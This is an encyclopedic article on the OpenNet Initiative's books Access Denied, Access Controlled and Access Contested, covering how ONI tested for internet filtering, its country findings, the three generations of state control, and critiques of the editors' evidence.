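# Rafal Rohozinski and the OpenNet Initiative's Access books on internet control

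## The OpenNet Initiative and Access Denied, 2002–2008

Rafal Rohozinski, Ronald Deibert, John Palfrey and Jonathan Zittrain edited three MIT Press books on how states control the internet: *Access Denied* (2008), *Access Controlled* (2010) and *Access Contested* (2011). The books grew out of the OpenNet Initiative (ONI), a research partnership that ran tests inside dozens of countries to find which websites people there could not open. ONI first studied filtering, the blocking of chosen websites, addresses or keywords, usually at internet providers or at the gateways connecting a country's network to the rest of the world. *Access Controlled* placed filtering in a scheme of three "generations" of control, and *Access Contested* focused on Asia.

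ONI ran from 2002 to 2014. Its founding partners were the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which Deibert directed; the Berkman Center for Internet & Society at Harvard Law School, where Palfrey and Zittrain worked; and the Advanced Network Research Group at Cambridge. The Oxford Internet Institute joined later. The Open Society Institute gave the first grant, and a $3 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation paid for most of the first book.

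Rohozinski directed the Cambridge group and, like the other three editors, was a principal investigator of ONI. His group covered the Middle East and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the books' label for twelve former Soviet countries including Russia, Ukraine and Georgia. It depended on local partners, including a network of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from nine CIS countries. In the preface to *Access Denied*, Palfrey recalls that Cambridge sometimes had to pay its partners in small banknotes stuffed into plain envelopes. Members of the team suffered harassment and arrest, and one died "under questionable circumstances".

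Rohozinski later headed the SecDev Group, a consultancy that took over Cambridge's place in the partnership. He also ran Psiphon, a company that makes software for reaching blocked web pages. Some of the people who measured censorship therefore also worked to defeat it. Zittrain and Palfrey acknowledge in their introduction that the contributors tend to favour the free flow of information.

### How a test worked

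A page may fail to load because the server is down or the line is congested, and a censor may want a block to look like either. ONI therefore compared results from inside a country with results from a control location that had an unrestricted connection. Deibert and Rohozinski describe the method in *Beyond Denial*, the opening chapter of the 2010 volume. Researchers first drew up two lists of web addresses. The global list was the same for every country and held mostly well-known sites in English, on subjects from human rights to gambling. The local list held sites that mattered in one country, usually in its own language, including any that people there had already reported as blocked. Testers inside the country then ran ONI's software, which requested the listed addresses through each of the main internet providers, typically for at least two weeks and on at least two occasions. The software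 made the same requests at the same time from the control location.

ONI treated a page as down if it failed both inside the country and at the control location. It inferred censorship only if the page loaded reliably at the control location but failed inside the country. One of its contributors explained this rule in *The Internet and Elections*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers.

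In an invented example, activists in a fictional country publish documents about bribery in the ports at harbour-watch.example. Researchers put the address on the local list, and testers request it through three providers. On the first day it fails at all three, but it also fails at the control location, so the result counts as an outage. From the second day on, it loads at the control location every time. The first provider now returns a blockpage, the plainest sign of filtering, with a notice that the authorities have forbidden the site. The second provider returns only an error, because its domain name server, the machine that translates names into numerical addresses, has been deliberately tampered with and answers with 127.0.0.1, which points back to the user's own computer. At the third provider the page loads. ONI would record a block at two of the three providers, in a country that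 leaves filtering to its providers.

Other blocks are harder to diagnose. A provider can refuse all traffic to a numerical address, which is cheap and quick but also cuts off every other site on the same server. When Pakistan blocked one Baloch separatist site this way, it also blocked more than 52,000 others. China's equipment broke the connection when a web address contained a forbidden phrase such as "falun gong". Tunisia showed its users a French imitation of a browser's error page, and Uzbekistan redirected its users to Microsoft's search engine.

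ONI sorted its findings into four themes, which its *Country Profiles* define. The political theme covers opposition to the government, human rights, minority rights and religious movements. The social theme covers sexuality, gambling, drugs and other matters that may offend. The conflict and security theme covers armed conflicts, border disputes, separatists and militants. The internet tools theme covers services such as email, web hosting, translation, internet telephony and circumvention.

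The researchers rated each country on each theme. Filtering is pervasive if it has both depth and breadth, blocking a large portion of the targeted content in several categories. It is substantial if it has only one of these, and selective if it affects a small number of sites or a single issue. "Suspected" means that connections behaved abnormally but the researchers could not confirm tampering. "No evidence" means that testing found no blocked sites, though some may have existed.

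### What the survey found

Robert Faris of the Berkman Center and Nart Villeneuve of the Citizen Lab report the results in the first chapter of *Access Denied*. In 2006 ONI tested thousands of websites through more than 120 providers in 40 countries (the 2010 volume gives 41). Faris and Villeneuve count 26 countries with evidence of filtering, but that total includes Belarus and Kazakhstan, where they only suspected it. ONI confirmed filtering in 24:

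- in the Middle East and North Africa: Bahrain, Iran, Jordan, Libya, Morocco, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen;
- in Asia: China, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam;
- in the CIS: Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan;
- in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia.

ONI found no evidence of filtering in the other 14 places, including Russia, Ukraine, Egypt and Malaysia. In Russia, though, it had tested only some providers in Moscow.

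What these governments blocked differed a good deal, as a selection of the ratings shows.

| Country | Political | Social | Conflict and security | Internet tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | pervasive | pervasive | substantial | pervasive |
| China | pervasive | substantial | pervasive | substantial |
| Tunisia | pervasive | pervasive | selective | substantial |
| Saudi Arabia | substantial | pervasive | selective | substantial |
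| Pakistan | selective | substantial | pervasive | selective |
| South Korea | no evidence | selective | pervasive | no evidence |
| Singapore | no evidence | selective | no evidence | no evidence |
| Belarus | suspected | suspected | no evidence | no evidence |

South Korea blocked North Korean sites and little else, and Singapore blocked a handful of pornographic sites, but few countries filtered only one kind of content. Vietnam gave pornography as its reason for filtering, yet blocked little pornography and a great deal of political criticism. Across the survey, censors blocked sites in local languages about twice as often as sites in English or other international languages. Blogs and political parties were the most frequent targets, although the figure for blogs is inflated because Pakistan and Ethiopia blocked all of Google's Blogspot service.

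The survey cannot give a worldwide rate of filtering because ONI chose countries where it expected to learn something and sites it expected to find blocked. It left out Cuba and North Korea because it could not protect testers there, and most of Europe and North America because others already understood filtering in those regions better. Faris and Villeneuve also call the ratings subjective, since blocking Wikipedia matters far more than blocking one obscure page and a simple count of sites doesn't reflect that difference.

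Governments that filtered political content heavily scored badly on the World Bank's index of "voice and accountability", as one would expect. But the researchers were puzzled that some authoritarian-leaning governments, such as those of Russia and Algeria, did not appear to filter at all.

### "Good for Liberty, Bad for Security?"

In the book's sixth chapter, Deibert and Rohozinski explain the motives for control mainly through securitisation, or presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Governments promoted the internet as a benign public good in the 1990s. In their account, governments began to treat it as something to be secured once they saw who else was using it.

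Deibert and Rohozinski divide those users into three groups. Civic networks are peaceful movements for causes such as human rights or the environment. One was the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which from about 1995 used the internet to work out a common strategy among members in more than seventy countries. Resistance networks are more radical, and some of what they do is illegal in some places. Supporters of Mexico's Zapatista rebels, for instance, built tools to overload websites as a protest against the Mexican government. "Dark nets" are armed movements, criminal gangs and the closed networks through which migrants send money home. Deibert and Rohozinski count all three groups as part of civil society because all are forms of voluntary collective action outside the state, the family and the market. All three also used the same cheap and loosely regulated medium, so a state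 has trouble denying it to militants without denying it to everyone else.

The chapter's main claim is therefore that governments justify filtering by pointing to militants and criminals, but that the filtering also harms civic networks. In Pakistan, for example, the regulator wanted to block blogs carrying images offensive to Islam, but it blocked all of Blogspot, including blogs that criticised those images.

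Much of the evidence in the chapter, though, looks more like deliberate targeting than collateral damage. China blocked 48 of the human rights sites on ONI's lists, including those of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. In Iran, ONI tested 533 Iranian blogs in 2005 and found 86 blocked, 35 of which had been accessible a year earlier. Iran could have blocked whole blogging services with less effort, but it mostly targeted individual writers. In cases like these, governments went after civic networks directly and used the language of security as a pretext.

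Deibert and Rohozinski concede that there is "no plain answer" to how much filtering is motivated by security fears. States that block internet telephony, for example, may be protecting a telephone monopoly. Sudan, Tunisia, Oman and Saudi Arabia all used SmartFilter, an American product with a category for anonymity tools, so an official could block those tools by ticking a box. The chapter's country counts also need some care, because it lists Algeria and Kyrgyzstan among the countries that block sites, while Faris and Villeneuve report no evidence of filtering in either.

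Activists and programmers, as well as states, were securitising the internet. They had begun to defend it as a place for free expression, using tools such as Tor and Psiphon and research such as ONI's own. Deibert and Rohozinski expected neither side to win outright, and concluded that the internet has no "natural" tendency towards freedom or control.

### Two elections and just-in-time blocking

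Before the survey began, ONI had encountered interference that its test could not detect. In early 2005 it monitored five leading providers in Kyrgyzstan through a parliamentary election and its aftermath. On 26 February a surge of traffic disabled every website hosted by two of them, ElCat and AsiaInfo, which carried the sites of many political parties, news outlets and NGOs. This was apparently a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a website until it stops working. In response, providers in Russia and Europe cut off both companies' addresses, so the sites became unreachable abroad as well. Someone signing as "Shadow Team" then demanded by email that the companies remove the sites of two newspapers, MSN and Respublica. ElCat suspended Respublica's site, apparently with the publishers' agreement, to keep its many other customers online.

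In its bulletin of 5 March, one of four in *Special Report* (2005), the OpenNet Initiative suspected that a common computer worm was causing part of the trouble and that Shadow Team was a lone hacker with no clear political motive. Six weeks later, its *Kyrgyz Elections Monitor Interim Findings* (2005) attributed the attack to hired professionals who controlled a large network of infected computers. The evidence pointed towards Ukraine. The machine directing the attack was in the United States but registered to an address in Kiev, and the threatening emails seemed to come from a Ukrainian account.

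ONI found no evidence of who had ordered the attack, and noted that both the government and the opposition could have gained from it. The newspapers could still print, and some opposition leaders were already calling the attack a government censorship campaign. ElCat could not pursue the matter, because American police would act only on a request from the Kyrgyz state and the company could not manage a lawsuit in an American court. Kyrgyzstan still passed ONI's standard test, since none of the five providers had filtered anything.

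ONI prepared for the March 2006 presidential election in Belarus. Almost all of the country's international traffic passed through the state company Beltelecom, so the government could filter it. According to OpenNet Initiative's *The 2006 Presidential Election in Belarus*, tests between June 2005 and January 2006 showed that the government was not yet filtering political sites. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Belarus, press attacks continue on election weekend and beyond* (2006) relayed press reports that several independent news and human rights sites were hard or impossible to reach throughout the election weekend. The provider for one of them, the news agency Belapan, told it that heavy traffic was to blame.

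ONI's own results were mixed. When it announced its report, ONI stressed that opposition and independent sites had on average stayed accessible, with serious disruptions "at strategic moments during and after the vote". In *Access Denied*, Deibert and Rohozinski list faults in the domain name system, attacks on opposition sites hosted abroad, and a failure that cut off all internet access in Minsk during the street protests. In *The Internet and elections* (2006), ONI also acknowledged that some of the opposition's complaints had been misguided.

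The control location, which was the method's strength elsewhere, did not help here because the suspect sites failed, often intermittently, from every connection ONI tried. ONI's rule classed such failures as outages, but flooding a site with traffic or corrupting its domain name record at the source also makes it fail everywhere. The Light Blue Touchpaper contributor says that ONI asked the sites' operators for server logs that might prove an attack. It received none, probably because the logs would have exposed the sites' visitors. The contributor would not rule out incompetence and called for software that could record, packet by packet, why a connection failed.

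Later testing was largely inconclusive and supported a rating of no more than "suspected." The OpenNet Initiative's *Internet Filtering in Belarus in 2006-2007* reports that gay and lesbian sites, which official policy had banned since 2005, were unreachable through every provider tested except the state-owned Beltelecom.

Deibert and Rohozinski called both cases just-in-time blocking, which makes content unavailable only when it matters most, such as during an election. China's filters worked continuously from standing lists, whereas just-in-time blocking lasts days or weeks and can take almost any form, from a legal order to a rented cyberattack. In October 2006, shortly before a presidential election, Tajikistan told providers to block two opposition sites, citing its policy on information security. Before Uganda's election, the communications regulator had one site critical of the government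 blocked, which also cut off 657 unrelated sites at the same IP address.

A brief attack appeals to a government because it is cheap and its sponsor can deny it, whereas permanent filtering costs money and attracts bad publicity, which matters to a poor country dependent on foreign aid. The "colour revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005, in which protesters organised partly online, had shown rulers the danger of having no control. Brief attacks also offered a possible answer to the puzzle that Faris and Villeneuve had left open, since a government with no permanent filter might be waiting for the week when it needed one. Deibert and Rohozinski expected such attacks to become a normal part of election campaigns, and expected parties and activists to use them as well as states, because they could buy them too.

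The concept is more convincing than the evidence for state involvement. Tajikistan and Uganda issued orders, but in Kyrgyzstan nobody knows who the customer was, and in Belarus ONI could not prove that every failure was deliberate. Yet the chapter presents the Kyrgyz and Belarusian elections as documented instances of this kind of filtering, which is more than ONI's own reports had claimed. Deibert and Rohozinski, who wrote the chapter, stood by it in 2010, writing that what they had first taken for anomalies were in fact "emerging norms".

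## Access Controlled and the three generations of control, 2010

*Access Controlled* (Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues, 2010) builds a general account of internet control around those emerging norms. It has six thematic chapters, followed by regional overviews and country profiles. In the preface, Deibert and Rohozinski report tests in more than 65 countries but concentrate on the members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), 56 states across North America, Europe and the CIS. They thought that the OSCE's post-communist members were inventing new techniques of control while its rich democracies were making control respectable. The OpenNet Initiative acknowledges the OSCE's support for the book's publication.

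### The puzzle of RUNET

*Control and Subversion in Russian Cyberspace*, the second chapter, by Deibert and Rohozinski, opens with the contrast between the CIS's mostly undemocratic governments and its mostly unfiltered internet. The Economist Intelligence Unit's 2008 democracy index classed six of the twelve CIS countries as authoritarian, four, including Russia, as hybrid regimes, and the other two, Ukraine and Moldova, as flawed democracies. Yet ONI, which had tested the CIS more deeply and more regularly than any other region, found extensive, persistent filtering only in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. In the other ten countries, people could open much the same pages as people in the freest parts of the world.

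Governments had good reason to care about RUNET, the Russian-language internet of the CIS countries. It had more than 55 million users in the region and its own social networks and email services. Yandex, a Russian search engine, had 70 percent of the Russian search market, compared with Google's 18 to 20 percent, and claimed more readers than three leading newspapers combined. As states increased their control over the press and television, well-known journalists and politicians moved online.

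Deibert and Rohozinski badly overstate the growth of RUNET, which they put at an average of 7,208 percent between 2000 and 2008, more than five times the rate in the Middle East. Their figure is a plain average of twelve national growth rates, so Uzbekistan, which went from about 7,500 users to 2.4 million, counts for as much as Russia, which went from about 3.1 million to 38 million. Based on the same table, the twelve CIS countries together had about 3.7 million users in 2000 and 55.8 million in 2008. That is an increase of about 1,400 percent, roughly the same as in the Middle East.

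Deibert and Rohozinski explain the puzzle by arguing that CIS governments did control RUNET, but in ways that ONI's test could not detect. These governments had seen in the colour revolutions that an opposition organising online could be dangerous, but they had also learned that it was easy to disrupt, intimidate and mislead. Such methods leave no technical trace, so much of the chapter's evidence comes from fieldwork by ONI's regional partners. Deibert and Rohozinski sort ten instruments of control into three generations.

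| Generation | Purpose | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| First | to block listed content permanently | internet filtering; policing of cybercafés |
| Second | to deny access when the state needs to, with little risk of discovery | legal environment; informal removal requests; technical shutdowns; computer network attacks |
| Third | to watch opponents and to out-compete, discredit or demoralise them | warrantless surveillance; national cyberzones; state-sponsored information campaigns; direct action |

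### First-generation controls

Uzbekistan is the main example of first-generation control in the CIS. A special department of the SNB, the country's security service, monitored the internet and drew up lists of sites to block. It passed the lists to internet providers, which had to block the sites. The department then made spot checks to see that they had. SNB officers also watched internet cafés and often enlisted the owners to report customers who tried to open banned sites. Many cafés put up notices warning that looking at illegal sites could lead to a fine or arrest.

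Turkmenistan needed less elaborate controls, because the state company Turkmentelekom was the only internet provider and could filter all traffic at a single point. Until late 2007 it also kept access so scarce and expensive that few people could get online.

### Second-generation controls

Second-generation controls have an overt track of laws and a covert track of pressure and technical interference that a government can deny.

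The most ingenious of the laws required websites to register with the authorities. Kazakhstan and Belarus had such laws, and Russia was considering one. Registered sites became subject to national rules on slander and forbidden content, so the state could prosecute their owners for what appeared on them, while unregistered sites were illegal and could be blocked. This applied to foreign broadcasters too. If the BBC had readers in Kazakhstan, it could register and be subject to Kazakh slander law, or stay unregistered and give the government legal grounds to filter its site.

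Other laws worked more simply. The authority in charge of Kazakhstan's national domain regularly cancelled the registrations of opposition sites. It also cancelled that of the comic character Borat's website, saying that its owners did not live in Kazakhstan. Several independent news sites in Kazakhstan were suspended merely for linking to articles about corruption among senior officials. Belarus used its slander law against a man whose website carried cartoons of the president. Belarus and Uzbekistan held journalists and editors responsible for the "veracity" of whatever they published, which encouraged them to censor themselves.

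Governments could also invoke national security in a crisis. When protests after Armenia's presidential election of February 2008 turned violent, President Kocharian declared a 20-day state of emergency. According to *CIS Overview*, the book's regional report, he instructed the national domain registrar to suspend some independent and opposition sites, including one that carried the BBC's Armenian service. The authorities also had YouTube blocked, apparently because users had posted footage of the riots. That August, during its war with Russia, Georgia ordered internet providers to block Russian media, and some people in Tbilisi took the sudden loss of access as a sign that Russian troops were about to enter the capital.

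The covert track begins with governments quietly asking providers to block sites. Providers in the CIS knew that refusing could lead to a visit from the tax police or the loss of their licence. In Russia the largest providers also had close ties to the state. Several of them, including TransTeleKom and Rostelecom, filtered or deregistered Kompromat.ru, a site known for publishing documents about official corruption. The site was unreachable throughout the early 2008 presidential election. Service later returned, and the official explanation was that the block had been accidental. In Azerbaijan providers filtered sites critical of President Aliyev, apparently at the request of the security department in the president's office.

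A government could also switch off a whole service. Around its 2006 election, Belarus interrupted text messaging and the internet to hamper street protests. Officials at first denied the interruptions, then blamed technical faults.

DDoS attacks also belong to the covert track. In 2008 they hit the websites of major opposition leaders and human rights groups around elections in many parts of the CIS. Sometimes the attackers were volunteers, known as "patriotic hackers". One Russian hacker who repeatedly brought down Kavkaz Center, a pro-Chechen website, admitted that officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB) had encouraged him.

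### Third-generation controls

Governments using third-generation controls leave information available but target the people who use it, partly through surveillance. Russia's SORM-II rules, which took effect in 2000, required internet providers to install, at their own expense, equipment that gave the FSB access to their customers' traffic. Providers that objected lost their licences. Kazakhstan copied the rules, and Belarus used a similar system.

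The book's two accounts of SORM do not quite agree. Deibert and Rohozinski write that new legislation in 2008 allowed the FSB to monitor all traffic without specific warrants. In the regional report, the OpenNet Initiative says that Russian law still required a court order but the FSB did not bother to get one. It also relays doubts about whether the FSB could analyse everything it collected. The result for a user in Moscow was much the same either way, but only the first account is evidence that the law itself permitted the practice.

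It is harder to establish how often police or security services used such powers. In July 2008 a Moldovan court ordered the seizure of twelve people's computers over critical comments they had allegedly posted about the governing party. Nobody outside the case knew how the authorities had identified them, though some suspected that a provider had handed over their IP addresses.

National cyberzones are cheap connections that reach only sites within a country's own domain. Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Russia were connecting schools this way, and some Kazakh and Tajik providers liked it because it saved them from paying for international traffic. Customers liked the price and the local-language content. In 2007 Russian officials suggested a separate Cyrillic network with its own addressing scheme. A closed zone of this kind makes a block list unnecessary because users cannot reach foreign sites.

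State-sponsored information campaigns flood a discussion instead of shutting it down. Deibert and Rohozinski describe "Internet Brigades" that joined online debates to confuse or discredit opponents, posted ready-made propaganda, skewed internet polls and published critics' personal details. Around elections in Russia, the pro-government youth movement Nashi swamped critical blog posts and comments with its own, including on opposition sites. ONI judged this more effective at silencing the opposition than filtering would have been. However, it had not monitored those elections itself and relied on press reports for its account of Nashi.

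The last instrument, direct action, happens offline. According to numerous accounts, pro-government groups in Russia read opposition websites to learn where rallies would take place. Some opposition members then received mobile phone calls warning them to stay away or risk a beating. In one documented case, pro-government activists spread false information that led opposition supporters into an ambush, where several were severely beaten.

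### How well the scheme holds

The three generations of control make more sense as degrees of subtlety than as historical stages. Deibert and Rohozinski say that the three can exist side by side, although the word "generation" suggests that each replaces the one before. Their summary table marks Belarus for nearly all ten instruments. Their dates also don't follow the numbering. SORM-II took effect in 2000 and their source on the Internet Brigades dates from 2003, but by their account substantial filtering in the CIS began only in 2004.

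The boundary between the first two generations depends largely on timing. Deibert and Rohozinski count a permanent block on a website as first-generation and a block timed to a crisis as second-generation, even though a provider uses the same equipment for both. Armenia and Georgia could therefore filter websites in 2008 and still count as having no first-generation controls.

Deibert and Rohozinski conclude from these categories that none of the six more democratic CIS countries used first-generation controls, while the most authoritarian governments often used all three generations. Part of that pattern follows from the definition of first-generation controls, which puts the Armenian and Georgian blocks in another category. The evidence supports the narrower claim that none of the six had a standing national filtering programme.

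Some of their explanations for the pattern are also weaker than others. The idea that authoritarian rulers fear unrest more, and so try to close every channel, is plausible. But Deibert and Rohozinski also suggest that governments filter more readily where few people are online, because the internet matters less to politics there. They say that the six authoritarian countries, apart from Belarus, had some of the lowest rates of internet use in the region. But their own table shows Azerbaijan at 18.3 percent, the third-highest of the twelve. Armenia and Georgia, at 5.8 and 7.8 percent, were among the lowest, and neither filtered permanently.

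Attribution is the most serious weakness. Deibert and Rohozinski report a strong suspicion that the DDoS attacks on Estonia in May 2007, which followed the removal of a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, were carried out by patriotic hackers answering unofficial calls from the FSB. They concede that several investigations of the attacks during the 2008 war in Georgia, including one by ONI's sister project, the Information Warfare Monitor, had found no definitive evidence against the Russian security forces. The Russian government denied responsibility but did little to stop attackers recruiting openly on Russian websites. For Kyrgyzstan in 2005, a note to the summary table now names "rogue elements inside the security services" as suspects but still lists the customer as unknown.

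Deniability is part of the definition of a second-generation control, so the theory fits cases with or without proof. Without an independent test, such as a leaked order or a confession, almost any well-timed failure could count as an example. It is also unclear why cross-border attacks belong in the scheme. Another note to the table says that Armenian and Azerbaijani hackers' attacks on each other's countries are "not a content control mechanism", because their targets were foreign. The same reasoning would exclude the attacks on Estonia and Georgia, which the chapter includes.

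Some blocks originated in another country. ONI calls this upstream filtering, and the summary table has no column for it. For a few days in 2008, most Georgians could not open YouTube because their main provider bought its international connection from Turk Telecom, which was enforcing a Turkish ban. ONI had first seen upstream filtering in 2004, when an Uzbek provider that bought its connection from China Telecom showed a Chinese pattern of filtering.

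### Democracies, companies and armies

In the opening chapter, Deibert and Rohozinski extend the argument to the whole OSCE. They think the most important new norm there is a "security first" approach to the internet, which grew out of fear of terrorism and concern for children. Britain and Canada already had measures to block child pornography, European Union members were proposing to censor hate speech and militant Islamist material, and Australia had considered a national filter, but the plan stalled. Deibert and Rohozinski fear that such measures, whatever their merits, would give repressive governments a respectable precedent.

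*Access Controlled* also argues that control was passing to private companies, because they owned most of the cables, servers and websites people relied on. In China, search engines, including those of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, often removed more from their results than the government blocked. Western governments were requiring providers to keep records of their customers' communications and to police hate speech and copyright infringement. A company's decision about what to store, remove or hand over could therefore have political effects in several countries.

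Their third concern was preparation for war in cyberspace. Russia, China and the United States had all developed doctrines that included network attacks and psychological operations, and military planners in NATO countries were debating whether to use networks of hijacked computers. Deibert and Rohozinski saw an arms race in which each state's preparations alarmed the others, even though they all depended on the same infrastructure. They considered the military techniques closely related to those used against opposition movements in the CIS.

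The remaining thematic chapters take up particular parts of this picture:

- Hal Roberts and John Palfrey examine surveillance through the European Union's Data Retention Directive, and call the internet a "surveillance-ready technology", a phrase that the Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2010) picks out.
- Nart Villeneuve traces the history of controls on online child pornography and explains that many governments chose national filters over police cooperation to remove the material at its source.
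- Ethan Zuckerman shows how companies that host websites may remove controversial material simply because defending it costs more than the customer is worth.
- Colin Maclay assesses the Global Network Initiative, a pact in which Microsoft, Yahoo and Google undertook to regulate their own conduct in countries that demand censorship or user data.

### The forecasts of 2010

Deibert and Rohozinski predicted that first-generation filtering might become rarer, except for a few kinds of content, and that RUNET showed the future of control elsewhere. They argued that filtering was easy to get around with tools such as Tor and Psiphon, which were becoming more common with American and European support. Filtering also blocked harmless sites by accident and discouraged foreign investment and tourism, so its cost would rise as economies came to depend on the internet. They doubted that even China could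 sustain it in the long run, and thought that "the floodgates may open sooner rather than later".

Deibert and Rohozinski put more emphasis on the alternatives to filtering. Governments could now have private companies do much of the policing, and the rush to secure cyberspace was making surveillance acceptable and profitable. China already had examples of the newer methods alongside its firewall. Commenters known as the "50 cent" brigades, after their supposed fee per post, praised the government in online forums, and thousands of bloggers attacked foreign critics during the 2008 Olympics. Deibert and Rohozinski say they could not tell whether the state had organised the Olympic posts or only benefited from them.

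The OpenNet Initiative thought overt filtering on the Chinese or Iranian model was unlikely to spread across the CIS. Few governments there wanted to cut their countries off from the world economy, and most already had less visible ways to remove content or interrupt access in a crisis. Those that depended on aid and trade still feared being labelled human rights pariahs.

This last reason is in tension with the opening chapter, where Deibert and Rohozinski say that states no longer feared being treated as pariahs for openly saying they meant to control the internet. Both claims can be true only if regulation had become respectable while political block lists had not. But the same chapter describes democracies leading the way, perhaps unintentionally, towards a global norm of filtering political content. If that norm took hold, the stigma that was supposed to discourage filtering would weaken,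 and governments could add the newer controls without giving up the old ones.

The chapters state the prediction more cautiously than ONI's publicity did. The opening chapter says filtering "may be gradually superseded", whereas ONI's web page for *Access Controlled* said first-generation controls "are being replaced". If the prediction was right, ONI's own test was also becoming obsolete. Deibert and Rohozinski accepted this and wrote that ONI would need new methods to stay relevant.

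## Access Contested and the struggle over control in Asia, 2011

The first two books mostly described what states did to the internet. In the third, *Access Contested*, users, companies and states fight over control. Deibert and Rohozinski were already moving towards this view in *Liberation vs. Control* (2010), a *Journal of Democracy* essay adapted from the second book. They argue there that digital technology is neither inherently freeing nor inherently controlling.

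### The case against "liberation technology"

Deibert and Rohozinski argue that people regularly use inventions in ways their designers never imagined, and that those uses then influence what engineers build next. They therefore reject both the popular reporting that credited Twitter with helping Iran's Green Movement and YouTube with helping Burma's Saffron Revolution, and the pessimists' reply that the same tools let governments track people more closely than any earlier tyrant could. They compare cyberspace to a New York dominated by gangsters, where public authorities, companies, civic groups and criminals all hold some power.

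Deibert and Rohozinski draw much of their evidence from crime. A criminal enterprise called Koobface created thousands of false Facebook accounts every day, partly to lure people into downloading software that stole their credit-card numbers. Political attackers borrowed such methods. The hijacked computers that flooded Georgian government websites in 2008 had earlier been used to extort money from pornography and gambling sites. Deibert and Rohozinski add that writing malicious software can be a way out of poverty for young people in poor and authoritarian countries, and so "itself a form of liberation".

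The essay also lists "next-generation" controls. *Access Controlled* had covered most of them, but the essay gives more space to companies and to spying on activists. Skype's Chinese partner, Tom Online, secretly monitored the chats of pro-democracy activists, and outsiders found out only because the company had secured its servers badly. Attackers also set up a malicious website disguised as a Facebook petition for a Tibetan activist, and Reporters Without Borders unknowingly passed on the link.

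Deibert and Rohozinski warn governments against treating "firewall-busting" software as a cure for censorship. Such software gets a reader past a filter, but it does not protect a blogger from a slander suit or keep a website running during an attack. They think governments should fund it only as part of a political strategy. Rohozinski ran Psiphon, which made this kind of software, so the warning applied to his own product.

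The essay is more convincing against the optimists than against the pessimists. After a few opening examples of protest, nearly all its cases involve crime, espionage or repression, so a reader could easily conclude that control was winning.

### The four phases

In the opening chapter of *Access Contested*, the four editors divide the internet's history into four phases. Palfrey set out the same scheme in an article, which the Berkman Center's *Summary of Four Phases* (2011) condensed for a course on internet law.

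| Phase | Dates | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | to 2000 | Few restrictions; many people thought of cyberspace as a place apart, beyond ordinary law |
| Access denied | 2000–2005 | States begin to filter content at the national level |
| Access controlled | 2005–2010 | States add more flexible controls, at many points in the network and often at politically charged moments |
| Access contested | 2010 onwards | Users, companies and campaigners openly resist controls, while states prepare to attack adversaries online |

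One phase can contain all three generations of control, because a phase is a period and a generation is a type of control. In 2010 China was still blocking listed websites, a first-generation control. When the jailed activist Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, it also blocked search terms, a second-generation control. It organised commenters to steer online discussion as well, a third-generation control. The editors acknowledge that the phases also overlap, since the behaviour typical of each continued into the next.

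The starting date of the last phase, 2010, is the hardest to defend because *Access Denied* had already described online resistance. The editors claim that the contest had now "burst into the open", and Google's public break with China's censors in January 2010 is good evidence for this.

### A crisis of authority

In the second chapter, *Contesting Cyberspace and the Coming Crisis of Authority*, Deibert and Rohozinski argue that nobody any longer has an accepted right to decide how the internet should work. People disagree about what behaviour is acceptable online, who should govern the network, and on what principles. Deibert and Rohozinski call cyberspace "essentially contested", a phrase they take from the philosopher W. B. Gallie.

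Deibert and Rohozinski trace the crisis to several pressures that reinforce one another. The internet was spreading into every part of life, increasingly through mobile phones. Most new users in 2010 came from the developing world, and they expected these users to do more to shape the internet's future than any discussion at the Pentagon. Criminal techniques were coming into use in politics and espionage. Armed forces were setting up commands for network warfare, and the recently discovered Stuxnet worm had targeted the software that controls nuclear facilities.

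Governments were also writing rival rules through regional organisations. Deibert and Rohozinski report that members at one summit approved a Russian definition of "information war" that included "mass psychologic brainwashing" meant to destabilise a society. A government could easily apply such a broad definition to foreign journalism. The Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council had been discussing the internet as a challenge to national security and religious belief since 1997.

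Deibert and Rohozinski feared that frightened governments would go on to change the design of the network itself. The warning signs they list are service disruptions in countries including Nepal, Burma and Egypt, American proposals for an internet "kill switch", and talk of abolishing anonymity. They also note that analysts expected the existing 4.3 billion numerical addresses to run out in 2012, and that the main alternative system, IPv6, offered users much less anonymity.

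Some of these signs support the prediction better than others. A government can cut its country's connections for a week without altering how the internet works anywhere else. Compulsory identification or a new addressing system would change the network more deeply, but in 2011 compulsory identification was a proposal and the new addressing system had barely begun.

Deibert and Rohozinski propose political remedies in this period. *Cyber Wars* (2010) calls for arms control in cyberspace, new ways of monitoring the less visible controls, and a worldwide movement to defend the open internet. *Liberation vs. Control* adds that somebody will always regulate the internet, often a private company acting out of public view. They think the useful questions are who should take part, in which forum, and according to which values.

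The OpenNet Initiative encountered unclear authority at a United Nations forum on internet governance in Egypt in November 2009. Officials told the group to take down a banner for *Access Controlled* because it referred to China. The officials later cited a rule against advertising, which they seemed to enforce very unevenly.

Arms control is the most ambitious of these ideas and the least developed. An agreement banning attacks would be hard to enforce when nobody can prove who ordered them.

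### ONI Asia and the country profiles

The book grew out of ONI Asia, a project that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funded through its Pan-Asia Networking programme. ONI researchers from outside the region's own institutions had already studied eleven Asian countries. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *ONI-Asia*, the new project was meant to build up local researchers and campaigners who could take over the work when the funding ended. Rohozinski directed the project with Deibert and the regional coordinator, Al Alegre. His company, the SecDev Group, published its closing report. The *ONI-Asia final technical report* (2011) counts 14 local partners and describes their training in ONI's standard method as a key achievement.

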